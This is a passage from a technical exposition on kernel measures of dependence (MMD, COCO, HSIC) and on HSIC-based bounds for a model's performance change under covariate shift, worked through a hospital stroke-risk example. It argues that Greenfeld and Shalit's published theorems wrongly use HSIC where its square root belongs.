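$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2]}$$

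for any ratio in the larger class. The square root is 1.667 in the worked example, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.5$ give an error of at most 0.067. For a target that consists of a single group with a source share of 1%, the square root is 10 and the bound is 0.4, which is too large to be useful. The second moment of the ratio thus matters here much as it does for weighting, even though the developer never estimates the ratio.

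In simulations, Ye and Li also found that requiring calibration across more groups and finer ranges of predictions reduced the average residual in each group but could slightly raise the overall squared error. Running the algorithm for too long made the predictor fit noise, so they recommend using cross-validation to decide when to stop.

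## How do kernel measures of independence work?

Training for multiaccuracy repeatedly searches for functions that correlate with the residuals. Kernel methods avoid this search by using classes of functions for which a single formula bounds the covariance across the whole class. The formula covers pairs of functions, one of each variable, so it can handle many density ratios and many losses together.

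These methods start from the fact that zero covariance between two variables doesn't make them independent. Suppose that $X$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability and that $Y = X^2$. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^3] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 0,$$

because positive and negative values of $X$ cancel out, as they do for any distribution that is symmetric about zero and has a finite third moment. Yet $X$ determines $Y$ completely. Something similar happens if a stroke model makes its largest errors on the youngest and oldest patients. The size of the errors may have zero covariance with age, but the risk will still rise at a hospital with fewer middle-aged patients.

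Transforming the variables first can reveal the dependence. In this example, $\operatorname{Cov}(X^2, Y) = 2/9$. In general, $X$ and $Y$ are independent exactly when $\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), g(Y)) = 0$ for all bounded continuous functions $f$ and $g$. One direction is immediate, since functions of independent variables are independent. For the other, choose an $f$ that is 1 on an interval $A$ and falls quickly to 0 outside it, and a similar $g$ for an interval $B$. Their covariance is then close to

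$$P(X \in A,\, Y \in B) - P(X \in A)\,P(Y \in B).$$

If this difference is zero for every pair of intervals, $X$ and $Y$ are independent by definition.

Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian Distance Covariance*, point out that the bounded continuous functions are too large a class to use with a sample. If no two patients share a value of $X$ or of $Y$, the class contains functions $f$ and $g$ such that $f(X)$ and $g(Y)$ both equal 1 for the same half of the patients in the sample and $-1$ for the other half. The sample covariance of $f(X)$ and $g(Y)$ is then 1, even if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. A useful class must be large enough to detect every kind of dependence but must also penalise functions that vary this sharply.

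### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their features:

$$k(x, x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle.$$

If the features are $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, for example, the kernel is $xx' + x^2x'^2$. The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$. It corresponds to an infinite list of features, but calculations only need the values of the kernel.

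Every kernel generates a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is a set of functions with an inner product. The simplest functions in it are weighted sums of the kernel centred at a few points $z_i$, and the others are limits of such sums. With a Gaussian kernel, they are sums of bell curves. The RKHS norm of such a sum is given by

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,k(x, z_i), \qquad \|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,k(z_i, z_j).$$

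The name comes from the reproducing property, $f(x) = \langle f, \phi(x) \rangle$, by which an inner product with the features of $x$ gives the value of the function at $x$. It follows that the norm limits how fast a function can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| = \|f\|\sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

Suppose the kernel on age is Gaussian with a width of ten years, and a stroke model's conditional risk $m$ rises from 0.05 to 0.40. If the rise takes ten years, the norm of $m$ must be at least 0.39. If it happens between the ages of 79 and 80, the norm must be at least 3.5. A risk that jumps at an exact age is not in this RKHS, because every function in it is continuous.

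### Comparing two distributions

The mean embedding of a distribution $P$ is the average of its features, $\mu_P = \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(X)]$. By the reproducing property, $\langle f, \mu_P \rangle = \mathbb{E}_P[f(X)]$, so the embedding determines the average of every function $f$ in the RKHS. With the features $(x, x^2)$, the embedding consists of the averages of $X$ and $X^2$.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two mean embeddings. It equals the largest difference in averages over functions of norm at most one:

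$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\| = \sup_{\|f\| \le 1} \big|\mathbb{E}_P[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f(X)]\big|.$$

This gives another bound on the performance change for an analyst who knows the target inputs. Under covariate shift, if $m$ is in the RKHS,

$$|R_Q(h) - R_P(h)| = |\langle m,\, \mu_Q - \mu_P \rangle| \le \|m\|\;\mathrm{MMD}(P_X, Q_X).$$

In the worked example with two age groups, the simplest kernel is 1 for patients in the same group and 0 otherwise. The embeddings are then the group shares, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the distance between them is 0.566. The norm of $m$ is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.40^2} = 0.403$, so the bound is 0.228, compared with an actual change of 0.14. Subtracting a constant from $m$ doesn't affect the change in risk but can reduce the norm. Subtracting 0.225 gives values of $-0.175$ and 0.175 and a norm of 0.247, so the bound becomes 0.14, which equals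 the actual change.

The MMD is much easier to estimate than the Wasserstein distance when there are many inputs. With $N$ examples from each hospital, the error of the standard estimators shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ however many inputs there are, so halving it takes four times as much data. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, prove that no estimator has a better rate, under mild conditions on the kernel. However, using the MMD requires a stronger assumption about the conditional risk. With a Gaussian kernel, any function of norm at most 1 changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, but many functions that change this slowly, such as those with a kink, are not in the RKHS. The limit on $\|m\|$ also has to come from outside the target data, and under support mismatch it has to hold for inputs that the source never produces.

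### The cross-covariance operator, COCO and HSIC

Measuring dependence takes two kernels: $k$ for $X$, with features $\phi$, and $l$ for $Y$, with features $\psi$. If both lists of features are finite, the cross-covariance operator $C$ is the matrix of covariances between each feature of $X$ and each feature of $Y$. In general, $C$ is the object that satisfies

$$\langle f, C g \rangle = \operatorname{Cov}(f(X), g(Y))$$

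for every $f$ in the first RKHS and every $g$ in the second.

Constrained covariance (COCO), which Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, is the largest covariance over functions of norm at most one. This is the largest singular value of $C$. (The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions.) *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squares of all the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$:

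$$\mathrm{COCO} = s_1, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC} = \|C\|_{\mathrm{HS}}^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots$$

Since $s_1^2$ is one term of a sum in which no term is negative, COCO is at most the square root of HSIC, or root-HSIC. Hence, for functions of any norm,

$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), g(Y))| \le \|f\|\,\|g\|\;\mathrm{COCO} \le \|f\|\,\|g\|\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}.$$

For example, suppose that a hospital has three equally common age groups and puts each in its own ward. Let $X$ be a patient's age group and $Y$ the ward, and let both kernels be 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. The entries of $C$ are the joint probabilities minus the products of the separate ones, which come to $1/3 - 1/9 = 2/9$ on the diagonal and $0 - 1/9 = -1/9$ elsewhere:

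$$C = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are $1/3$, $1/3$ and 0. COCO is therefore 0.333, while HSIC is $1/9 + 1/9 = 0.222$ and root-HSIC is 0.471. The two measures differ because COCO uses only the most strongly related pair of functions, while HSIC also includes a second pair, unrelated to the first, with the same covariance.

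HSIC is also a squared MMD, between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the product of their marginals, for the kernel $k(x,x')\,l(y,y')$ on pairs, as Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*. The product of the marginals is the distribution that would result from shuffling the values of $Y$ among the patients. Root-HSIC is therefore the most that the average of a function of both variables, with norm at most one, can differ between real and shuffled pairs. COCO takes the same maximum over products $f(x)\,g(y)$ only, which also shows why it can't be larger than root-HSIC.

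Expanding the squared distance gives a formula that contains only kernel values. With $(X', Y')$ as an independent copy of $(X, Y)$,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{HSIC} = {} & \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')\,l(Y,Y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]\;\mathbb{E}[l(Y,Y')] \\ & - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,X') \mid X]\;\mathbb{E}[l(Y,Y') \mid Y]\,\big].\end{aligned}$$

In the ward example, this is $1/3 + 1/9 - 2/9 = 2/9$, as before.

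### When zero means independence

Independent variables always have an HSIC of zero. Whether the converse holds depends on the kernels. If both are linear, $k(x,x') = xx'$ and $l(y,y') = yy'$, HSIC is the squared covariance, which is zero for $Y = X^2$.

A kernel is characteristic if no two distributions have the same mean embedding. When both kernels are characteristic, HSIC and COCO are each zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, as is any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference $x - x'$ and whose Fourier transform covers all frequencies. Kalinke and Szabó (2024) note in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels* that, for three or more variables, characteristic kernels are not always enough to ensure that HSIC is zero only under independence.

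HSIC can be small even when two variables are strongly dependent. In an extreme example, Xu and colleagues take independent standard normal variables $X$ and $Y$ and replace the fifteenth decimal place of $Y$ with that of $X$. The mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals, is then about $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, because $X$ determines one digit of $Y$. But a Gaussian kernel of ordinary width treats numbers that differ only in that digit as almost identical, so HSIC is positive but too small to detect without an impractically large sample. A kernel on the fifteenth digit alone would make the dependence obvious.

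Analysts often set the width of a Gaussian kernel to the median distance between data points. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on a mixture of two normal distributions with added dimensions of independent noise. The resulting kernel detected the dependence with four noise dimensions and a reasonably large sample, but performed poorly with ten or more noise dimensions. Kernels they trained to detect the dependence needed far fewer samples.

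### Estimating HSIC from data

Given $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, let $K$ be the matrix with entries $k(x_i, x_j)$ and $L$ the matrix with entries $l(y_i, y_j)$. The standard estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

Multiplying $L$ by $H$ on both sides centres it: the row mean and the column mean are subtracted from each entry, and the overall mean is added back. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries in $K$ and the centred matrix. The estimate is high when patients with similar values of $X$ also tend to have similar values of $Y$.

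Take the three points $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which satisfy $y = x^2$. To keep the numbers simple, let both kernels be $2^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two values. This is a Gaussian kernel with a width of about 0.85. Distances of 0, 1 and 2 give kernel values of 1, $1/2$ and $1/16$, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac1{16} \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac1{16} & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 \\ 1 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad HLH = \frac19\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

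For instance, the first row of $L$ has mean $5/6$ and the overall mean is $7/9$, so the top left entry of $HLH$ is $1 - 5/6 - 5/6 + 7/9 = 1/9$. The diagonal entries contribute $(1 + 4 + 1)/9$ to the trace, the four entries next to the diagonal contribute $-4/9$ in total, and the remaining two entries contribute $\tfrac{1}{8}/9$ in total. The trace is $2.125/9 = 0.236$, and dividing by $n^2 = 9$ gives an estimate of 0.0262. Its square root is 0.162, whereas the ordinary covariance of the three points is zero.

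This estimate is the exact HSIC of the distribution that gives each data point probability $1/n$. So 0.0262 is also the true HSIC for the opening example, in which $X$ takes each of the three values with equal probability.

It would be wrong to conclude from these three points alone that $X$ and $Y$ are dependent. Pairing the same values differently, with the zero in $y$ next to $-1$ or $1$, gives a larger estimate of 0.0586. Every small sample contains accidental patterns, and because the estimate can't be negative, they don't cancel out on average. For independent variables and kernels with $k(x,x) = l(y,y) = 1$, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, give the average of the estimate as

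$$\frac{1}{n}\big(1 - \|\mu_X\|^2\big)\big(1 - \|\mu_Y\|^2\big),$$

up to terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. If $X$ and $Y$ had the same separate distributions as in the example but were independent, this would be about 0.001 for 100 pairs. That is small compared with 0.0262, but its square root is 0.031, which is not so small compared with 0.162.

An alternative estimator leaves out the terms that use the same data point twice and corrects the denominators. It has no bias, but it can be negative and needs at least four data points.

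To check whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, an analyst can shuffle the values of $Y$ a few hundred times and recompute the estimate after each shuffle. The test rejects independence if the original estimate exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. Gretton and colleagues tried this on pairs of vectors that were uncorrelated but dependent. When each vector had four dimensions, a test that divides the space into cells and counts the samples in each never detected the dependence, even with 2,048 samples. The HSIC test generally did well unless the dependence was slight.

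### How fast the estimates converge

For dependent variables, the error of the estimated HSIC is usually of order $n^{-1/2}$ and normally distributed in large samples. For independent variables, the estimate itself shrinks faster, like $1/n$. Root-HSIC has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ in both cases, since the square root of $1/n$ is $n^{-1/2}$.

Kalinke and Szabó prove that no estimator of root-HSIC can improve on this rate for a class of distributions that includes the normal ones. The result holds for characteristic kernels that are continuous, bounded and depend only on the difference between their arguments. For every estimator and every sample size $n$ from 2 upwards, some distribution in the class gives an error of at least $c/\sqrt{n}$ with probability at least 10%. The proof compares two independent normal variables with two whose correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. A sample of size $n$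 is too small to tell these cases apart reliably, but their values of root-HSIC differ by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues extend the result to much more general spaces and to unbounded kernels.

Although the rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, HSIC can shrink as dimensions are added. Kalinke and Szabó give an exact formula for HSIC with normal variables and Gaussian kernels. For two standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5 and kernels of width 1, root-HSIC is 0.104. If each variable also has nine components of independent noise and the width stays the same, root-HSIC falls to 0.00074. The bias of the standard estimate of HSIC is then as large as the true value even with 1.8 million samples, compared with about 14 samples without the noise. A larger width helps, but the experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that the median rule doesn't solve the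 problem.

### Squared or unsquared

Papers differ on whether "HSIC" means the squared norm of $C$ or the norm itself. The 2005 paper that introduced the term uses the squared norm, as do Xu and colleagues. Kalinke and Szabó use the norm, as do Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues, so their "HSIC" is root-HSIC. Some papers also divide the trace by $(n-1)^2$ instead of $n^2$. This makes little difference in large samples, but it changes the estimate for the three points above from 0.026 to 0.059.

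Any bound on a covariance must distinguish HSIC from its square root. Greenfeld and Shalit define HSIC as the squared norm but state that it is at least as large as every covariance between functions in the two classes. For functions of norm at most one, this is true of root-HSIC but not of HSIC. In the ward example, the largest covariance is 0.333, which is below the root-HSIC of 0.471 but above the HSIC of 0.222.

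## How does dependence between inputs and errors bound the worst loss increase?

If a stroke model's errors had the same distribution for every kind of patient, a new mix of patients could not change its risk. For models whose errors depend somewhat on the inputs, Greenfeld and Shalit bound the largest possible increase in risk by the HSIC between the input $X$ and the residual $Y - h(X)$. Labelled source data are enough to estimate this HSIC, and a single value covers a whole set of target distributions and a whole class of losses. However, the bounds printed in the paper are false because they use HSIC where they should use its square root.

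### From a covariance to root-HSIC

The bound needs one kernel for inputs and one for residuals. Let $C$ be the cross-covariance operator of $X$ and $Y - h(X)$ under the source. Suppose that the density ratio $w$ is in the RKHS of the input kernel, and that the loss $\ell$ depends only on the residual and is in the RKHS of the residual kernel. Under covariate shift, and without support mismatch,

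$$\begin{aligned} R_Q(h) - R_P(h) &= \operatorname{Cov}_P\big(w(X),\, \ell(Y - h(X))\big) \\ &= \langle w,\, C\ell \rangle \\ &\le \|w\|\,\|C\ell\| \\ &\le \|w\|\,\|\ell\|\;\mathrm{COCO} \\ &\le \|w\|\,\|\ell\|\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}. \end{aligned}$$

The covariance equals an inner product by the defining property of $C$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds this inner product by the product of the norms of $w$ and $C\ell$. COCO is the largest singular value of $C$, so applying $C$ to a function multiplies its norm by at most COCO. The last step uses the earlier inequality between COCO and root-HSIC.

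Adding a constant to $w$ or to $\ell$ leaves their covariance unchanged. The bound therefore holds with any constants $a$ and $b$ subtracted, and because $-\ell$ has the same norm as $\ell$, it limits decreases in risk as well as increases:

$$|R_Q(h) - R_P(h)| \le \|w - a\|\;\|\ell - b\|\;\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,\, Y - h(X))}.$$

Only $w - a$ and $\ell - b$ have to be in the two spaces. The RKHS of a Gaussian kernel on a continuous input contains no constant function except zero, so a bound that required $w$ itself to be in the space would not cover a target identical to the source, for which $w$ is 1 everywhere.

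Now take the worst case. Let the target set contain every target whose ratio has norm at most $M_F$ after subtracting a constant, and let the class of losses contain every function of the residual with norm at most $M_G$, again up to a constant. The largest performance change $\Delta(h)$ then satisfies

$$\Delta(h) \le M_F\,M_G\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,\, Y - h(X))}.$$

This is Theorem 6 of Greenfeld and Shalit with the square root restored and the allowance for constants added. Its only assumption about how the inputs produce the label is that $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same at source and target. The two limits $M_F$ and $M_G$ must come from outside the source data, and the kernels determine which ratios and losses the bound covers.

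In the worked example, $X$ is 1 for patients aged 80 and over and 0 for everyone else, and the model always predicts "no stroke". The residual is therefore $Y$ itself, which is also the zero-one loss. With the linear kernels $xx'$ and $rr'$, every function in either space is a multiple of its argument, and its norm is the size of its slope. The operator $C$ reduces to a single number,

$$\operatorname{Cov}_P(X, Y) = 0.1 \times 0.40 - 0.1 \times 0.085 = 0.0315,$$

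so COCO and root-HSIC are both 0.0315. The ratio rises from 0.556 to 5, which makes it $w(x) = 0.556 + 4.444x$. After subtracting 0.556, it has norm 4.444. The loss has norm 1. The bound is $4.444 \times 1 \times 0.0315 = 0.14$, exactly the actual change.

With other kernels, the subtracted constants make a large difference to the bound. If both kernels are 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, root-HSIC is 0.063. Without subtracting constants, the ratio has norm 5.03 and the loss has norm 1, so the bound is 0.317. Subtracting the midpoint of each function's two values reduces the norms to 3.143 and 0.707, which brings the bound back to 0.14.

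### Where the bound is loose

For one fixed loss, the covariance and the inner product both equal the performance change exactly. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is also exact for the worst case over target distributions, because equality holds when the ratio is a multiple of $C\ell$ plus a constant. This requires the ratio to be nonnegative when the constant is chosen to make its average 1.

For a particular target, the Cauchy-Schwarz step can make the bound much larger than the actual change in risk. In the earlier example, the hospital differs from the source only in having 20% left-handed patients instead of 10%, which leaves the risk unchanged. With linear kernels on both inputs, however, the ratio has norm 1.111 and the bound is $1.111 \times 0.0315 = 0.035$. The bound can't be lower, because it also has to cover a hospital where the share of patients aged 80 and over doubles from 10% to 20%.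 That hospital's ratio has the same norm, and its risk rises by $0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.035$.

Making the bound cover many losses loosens it further. Replacing $\|C\ell\|$ with $\|\ell\|$ times COCO treats every loss as if it were the one most strongly related to the inputs. Replacing COCO with root-HSIC then adds up relationships that no single pair of functions could capture at once. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) writes HSIC as a sum over as many singular values as the rank of $C$, so root-HSIC is at most the square root of that rank times COCO. In the earlier ward example, where the rank is 2, root-HSIC reaches this limit.

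A model that always predicts "no stroke" has a residual of either 0 or 1. Any function of a two-valued residual is a constant plus a multiple of the residual, so $C$ has at most one non-zero singular value for any choice of kernels, and COCO equals root-HSIC. A model that sometimes predicts a stroke can also produce false alarms, which have a residual of $-1$, and the two measures can then differ.

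An analyst who cares about only one loss $\ell$ can avoid the slack from covering many by using the residual kernel $\ell(r)\,\ell(r')$, which generates a space that contains only multiples of $\ell$. The loss then has norm 1, and root-HSIC equals $\|C\ell\|$. In the worked example, the linear kernel is this kernel because the zero-one loss equals the residual. However, the resulting bound covers only losses that are a multiple of $\ell$ plus a constant.

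### The missing square root

Greenfeld and Shalit omit the square root from the covariance inequality in the proofs of Theorems 3, 5 and 6, and Corollary 7 combines Theorems 3 and 6. All four results should therefore use the square root of HSIC instead of HSIC. Corollary 4 covers only the case where HSIC is zero, so it is correct as printed.

In the worked example, omitting the square root makes the bound too small. HSIC is $0.0315^2 = 0.00099$, so Theorem 6 as printed would give a bound of $4.444 \times 0.00099 = 0.0044$. The risk rises by 0.14, about 32 times that bound.

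No constant factor could correct the printed form, because its value depends on the choice of units. If an analyst codes the older group as 1,000 instead of 1, the covariance rises to 31.5 and the slope of the ratio falls to 0.004444. Their product is still 0.14, as it should be, since nothing about the hospitals has changed. With the squared covariance, however, the bound jumps from 0.0044 to 4.41. With Gaussian kernels, the printed form always makes the bound too small, because kernel values never exceed 1, so root-HSIC is at most 1 and its square is smaller still.

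The predictor with the lowest HSIC also has the lowest root-HSIC, so the correction doesn't change which predictor ranks best. But with the correction, cutting HSIC by a factor of 100 improves the guarantee by only a factor of 10.

The same problem appears in a later paper, *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021). It bounds how much a classifier's output changes when an attacker slightly alters the input, using the HSIC between the input and a hidden layer of the network. The paper's formula for HSIC gives the squared norm, but its proof repeats the inequality without the square root, citing Greenfeld and Shalit among others.

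That proof would still fail with the square root restored, because Wang and colleagues limit the largest value of each function instead of its RKHS norm, and a function with small values can have a very large norm. In the earlier example, two variables are independent except that they share their fifteenth decimal place. A function that is 1 when this digit is 5 or more and $-1$ otherwise never exceeds 1 in size. Applying it to both variables gives a covariance of 1, although HSIC with ordinary Gaussian kernels is almost zero. (The function jumps, but continuous functions can come as close to it as one likes.) Similarly, under covariate shift, a limit on the largest value of the density ratio does not limit its RKHS norm.

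*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training image classifiers to ignore irrelevant features such as backgrounds. It states the covariance inequality correctly, using HSIC to mean the unsquared norm, but its formula for estimating HSIC from data is the usual one for the squared norm. If the estimate is 0.0001, the norm is about 0.01, so putting the estimate straight into the bound would give a result 100 times too small.

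### The risk in a subgroup

A target may consist of a single group of source patients, as with a clinic that admits only those aged 80 and over. Theorem 5 bounds the risk in every such group at once. Let $A$ be a set of inputs with source probability at least $c$, and let $1_A$ be its indicator, which is 1 for patients in the group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that some function $s$ with norm at most $M_F$ is within $\delta$ of this indicator at every input. For a non-negative loss with norm at most $M_G$, the corrected theorem is

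$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y - h(X)) \mid X \in A] \le \Big(1 + \frac{2\delta}{c}\Big) R_P(h) + \frac{M_F\,M_G\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}}{c}.$$

To prove the bound, we first replace the indicator with $s$ in $\mathbb{E}_P[1_A(X)\,\ell]$, which changes the expectation by at most $\delta R_P(h)$. The average of $s(X)\,\ell$ is the product of the averages of $s(X)$ and $\ell$ plus their covariance, which root-HSIC bounds. Replacing the average of $s(X)$ with the probability of $A$ changes the product by at most another $\delta R_P(h)$. Dividing by the probability of $A$ then gives the bound.

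For the group $X = 1$ in the worked example, $c$ is 0.1. The indicator is $x$ itself, so it is in the linear RKHS with norm 1, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is

$$0.085 + \frac{0.0315}{0.1} = 0.40,$$

which is the true risk of the older patients. With HSIC in place of its square root, the result would be 0.095, less than a quarter of the true risk.

Greenfeld and Shalit compare the theorem with a naive bound, the source risk divided by $c$, which is the largest-ratio bound applied to a subgroup. Here it is $0.085/0.1 = 0.85$. When $\delta$ is zero, the kernel bound is the better of the two if

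$$M_F\,M_G\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}} < (1 - c)\,R_P(h).$$

In the example, this is $0.0315 < 0.0765$. For a model with very low source risk, the naive bound can be tighter even if the model's few errors depend only moderately on the inputs.

The allowance for approximation does not help with a sharp cutoff at age 80 if age is a continuous input and the source has patients just below and just above 80. Functions in a Gaussian RKHS are continuous, so $s$ has to be within $\delta$ of 0 and within $\delta$ of 1 at almost the same age, which requires $\delta$ to be at least one half. The factor $1 + 2\delta/c$ is then at least $1 + 1/c$, and the bound is worse than the naive one even before adding the HSIC term.

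Theorem 5 with a Gaussian kernel is therefore useful only when a gap in the source inputs separates the group from everyone else. Ages in whole years have such gaps, but they are only one year wide. With a kernel ten years wide, a function that rises from 0 at age 79 to 1 at age 80 has a norm of at least 10.

Measuring the quality of the approximation on average avoids the problem. If the loss is at most 1 and $\eta = \mathbb{E}_P|1_A(X) - s(X)|$, the same steps give

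$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y - h(X)) \mid X \in A] \le R_P(h) + \frac{M_F\,M_G\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}} + \eta\,(1 + R_P(h))}{c}.$$

The function $s$ can now rise gradually around age 80, as long as few source patients are near that age. A more gradual rise allows a smaller norm $M_F$ but makes $\eta$ larger.

### Squared error and the true function

The results so far limit how much the risk can change. Theorem 3 links HSIC to how well the predictor fits, under an additional assumption about the label:

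$$Y = f^*(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $X$. Suppose that the error in the fit, $f^* - h$, is in the input RKHS with norm at most $M_F$, or is a limit of such functions. Suppose also that the residual RKHS contains the identity function, $t(r) = r$, with norm at most $M_G$. The corrected theorem is

$$\operatorname{Var}_P\big(f^*(X) - h(X)\big) \le M_F\,M_G\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,\, Y - h(X))}.$$

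The proof applies the covariance bound to $f^*(X) - h(X)$ and the residual, $f^*(X) - h(X) + \varepsilon$. The noise $\varepsilon$ has zero covariance with any function of $X$, so the covariance between $f^*(X) - h(X)$ and the residual is the variance of $f^*(X) - h(X)$. Root-HSIC therefore bounds this variance.

The target's squared error then follows in two steps. At the source, the mean squared error is the variance in Theorem 3, plus the squared average error, plus the variance of the noise. Moving to the target adds at most the change allowed by Theorem 6, provided that the residual RKHS also contains the function $r^2$. Corollary 7 bounds the variance and the change by the same quantity, which is why a factor of 2 appears:

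$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y - h(X))^2\big] \le 2\,M_F\,M_G\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}} + \big(\mathbb{E}_P[f^*(X) - h(X)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_P[\varepsilon^2].$$

To compare these bounds on a numerical outcome, suppose the hospitals predict how many days a patient will stay, with the same age mixes as before. The predictions are right on average for younger patients and one day too short on average for those aged 80 and over. Chance also makes every stay a day longer or a day shorter, with equal probability at any age. The mean squared error is then 1.10 at the source and 1.50 at the target.

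Let the input kernel be linear and the residual kernel be $rr' + r^2r'^2$, so that the identity and the square each have norm 1. The residual and its square each have covariance 0.09 with $X$. Root-HSIC is therefore $0.09\sqrt{2} = 0.127$, and HSIC is 0.0162.

| Quantity | Actual value | Bound with root-HSIC | Printed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $f^*(X) - h(X)$ | 0.09 | 0.127 | 0.016 |
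| Increase in squared error | 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.072 |
| Squared error at the target | 1.50 | 2.14 | 1.15 |

The variance bound uses $M_F = 1$, which is the norm of $f^* - h$. The other two bounds use 4.444, which is the norm of the ratio up to a constant. All three printed bounds are smaller than the quantities they should limit.

The corrected Corollary 7 is valid, but its bound is looser than necessary for anyone with labelled source data. They can measure the source error of 1.10 and add the 0.566 from Theorem 6, which gives a bound of 1.67 instead of 2.14. The corollary is more useful as a reason to train a model to lower HSIC, because it shows that doing so lowers a limit on the worst squared error itself, not only on how much that error can rise.

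### What zero HSIC implies

If HSIC is zero, Theorem 3 implies that $f^*(X) - h(X)$ has zero variance. $h$ therefore equals the true function plus a constant, except possibly on inputs that have probability zero under the source (Corollary 4). For example, if the first hospital never treats anyone over 90, an HSIC of zero provides no evidence about the model's predictions for 95-year-olds.

With characteristic kernels, zero HSIC means that the residuals have the same distribution at every source input. Under covariate shift, they therefore have that same distribution in every target without support mismatch. The average of any loss that depends only on the residual then stays the same, even if neither the loss nor the density ratio belongs to an RKHS.

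Greenfeld and Shalit also point out that if the residual is independent of $X$, then the label is independent of $X$ given the prediction $h(X)$, because the label is the prediction plus the residual. The prediction thus contains all the information about the label that the inputs provide. The reverse does not hold. For example, if a model gives each age group its correct stroke probability, its predictions contain all the information about stroke that the age group provides, but its residuals still depend on age.

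That example conflicts with the assumption of independent noise. A yes-or-no label can satisfy the assumption only if everyone has the same risk or the inputs completely determine the outcome. In the worked example, the true probability is 0.05 for younger patients and 0.40 for older ones, so the variance of the label around it is 0.0475 and 0.24, respectively. Even the perfect probability model therefore has residuals that depend on age. With the kernels from the length-of-stay example, the root-HSIC for this model is 0.0173. Multiplying by 4.444 gives 0.077, which is exactly how much the model's squared error rises at the second hospital.

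The formulas in Theorem 3 and Corollaries 4 and 7 still hold without independent noise if $f^*(x)$ is the mean of the label at $x$, because their proofs only need the noise to average zero at every input. But Greenfeld and Shalit need full independence because they use zero HSIC as a training target. Without independence, the true function may itself have a positive HSIC, and another function may have a lower one. Theorem 6 holds whether or not the noise is independent.

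### Errors that are the same for everyone

A predictor can have zero HSIC and still be inaccurate. The earlier predictor, which outputs $x - 10$ when the label is $x$, has a squared error of 100 but an HSIC of zero. Its HSIC is zero because its residual is constant, and a constant is independent of every variable.

A Gaussian kernel depends only on differences between residuals, so adding the same constant to every prediction doesn't change HSIC. The same is true of the linear kernel, because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. But with the kernel $rr' + r^2r'^2$, adding a constant can change HSIC when it is positive, though an HSIC of zero remains zero.

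HSIC therefore can't determine the constant, and Greenfeld and Shalit use the source labels to estimate it separately. They average the residuals over the source data and add the result to every prediction. This makes the average source error zero and removes the squared average from Corollary 7.

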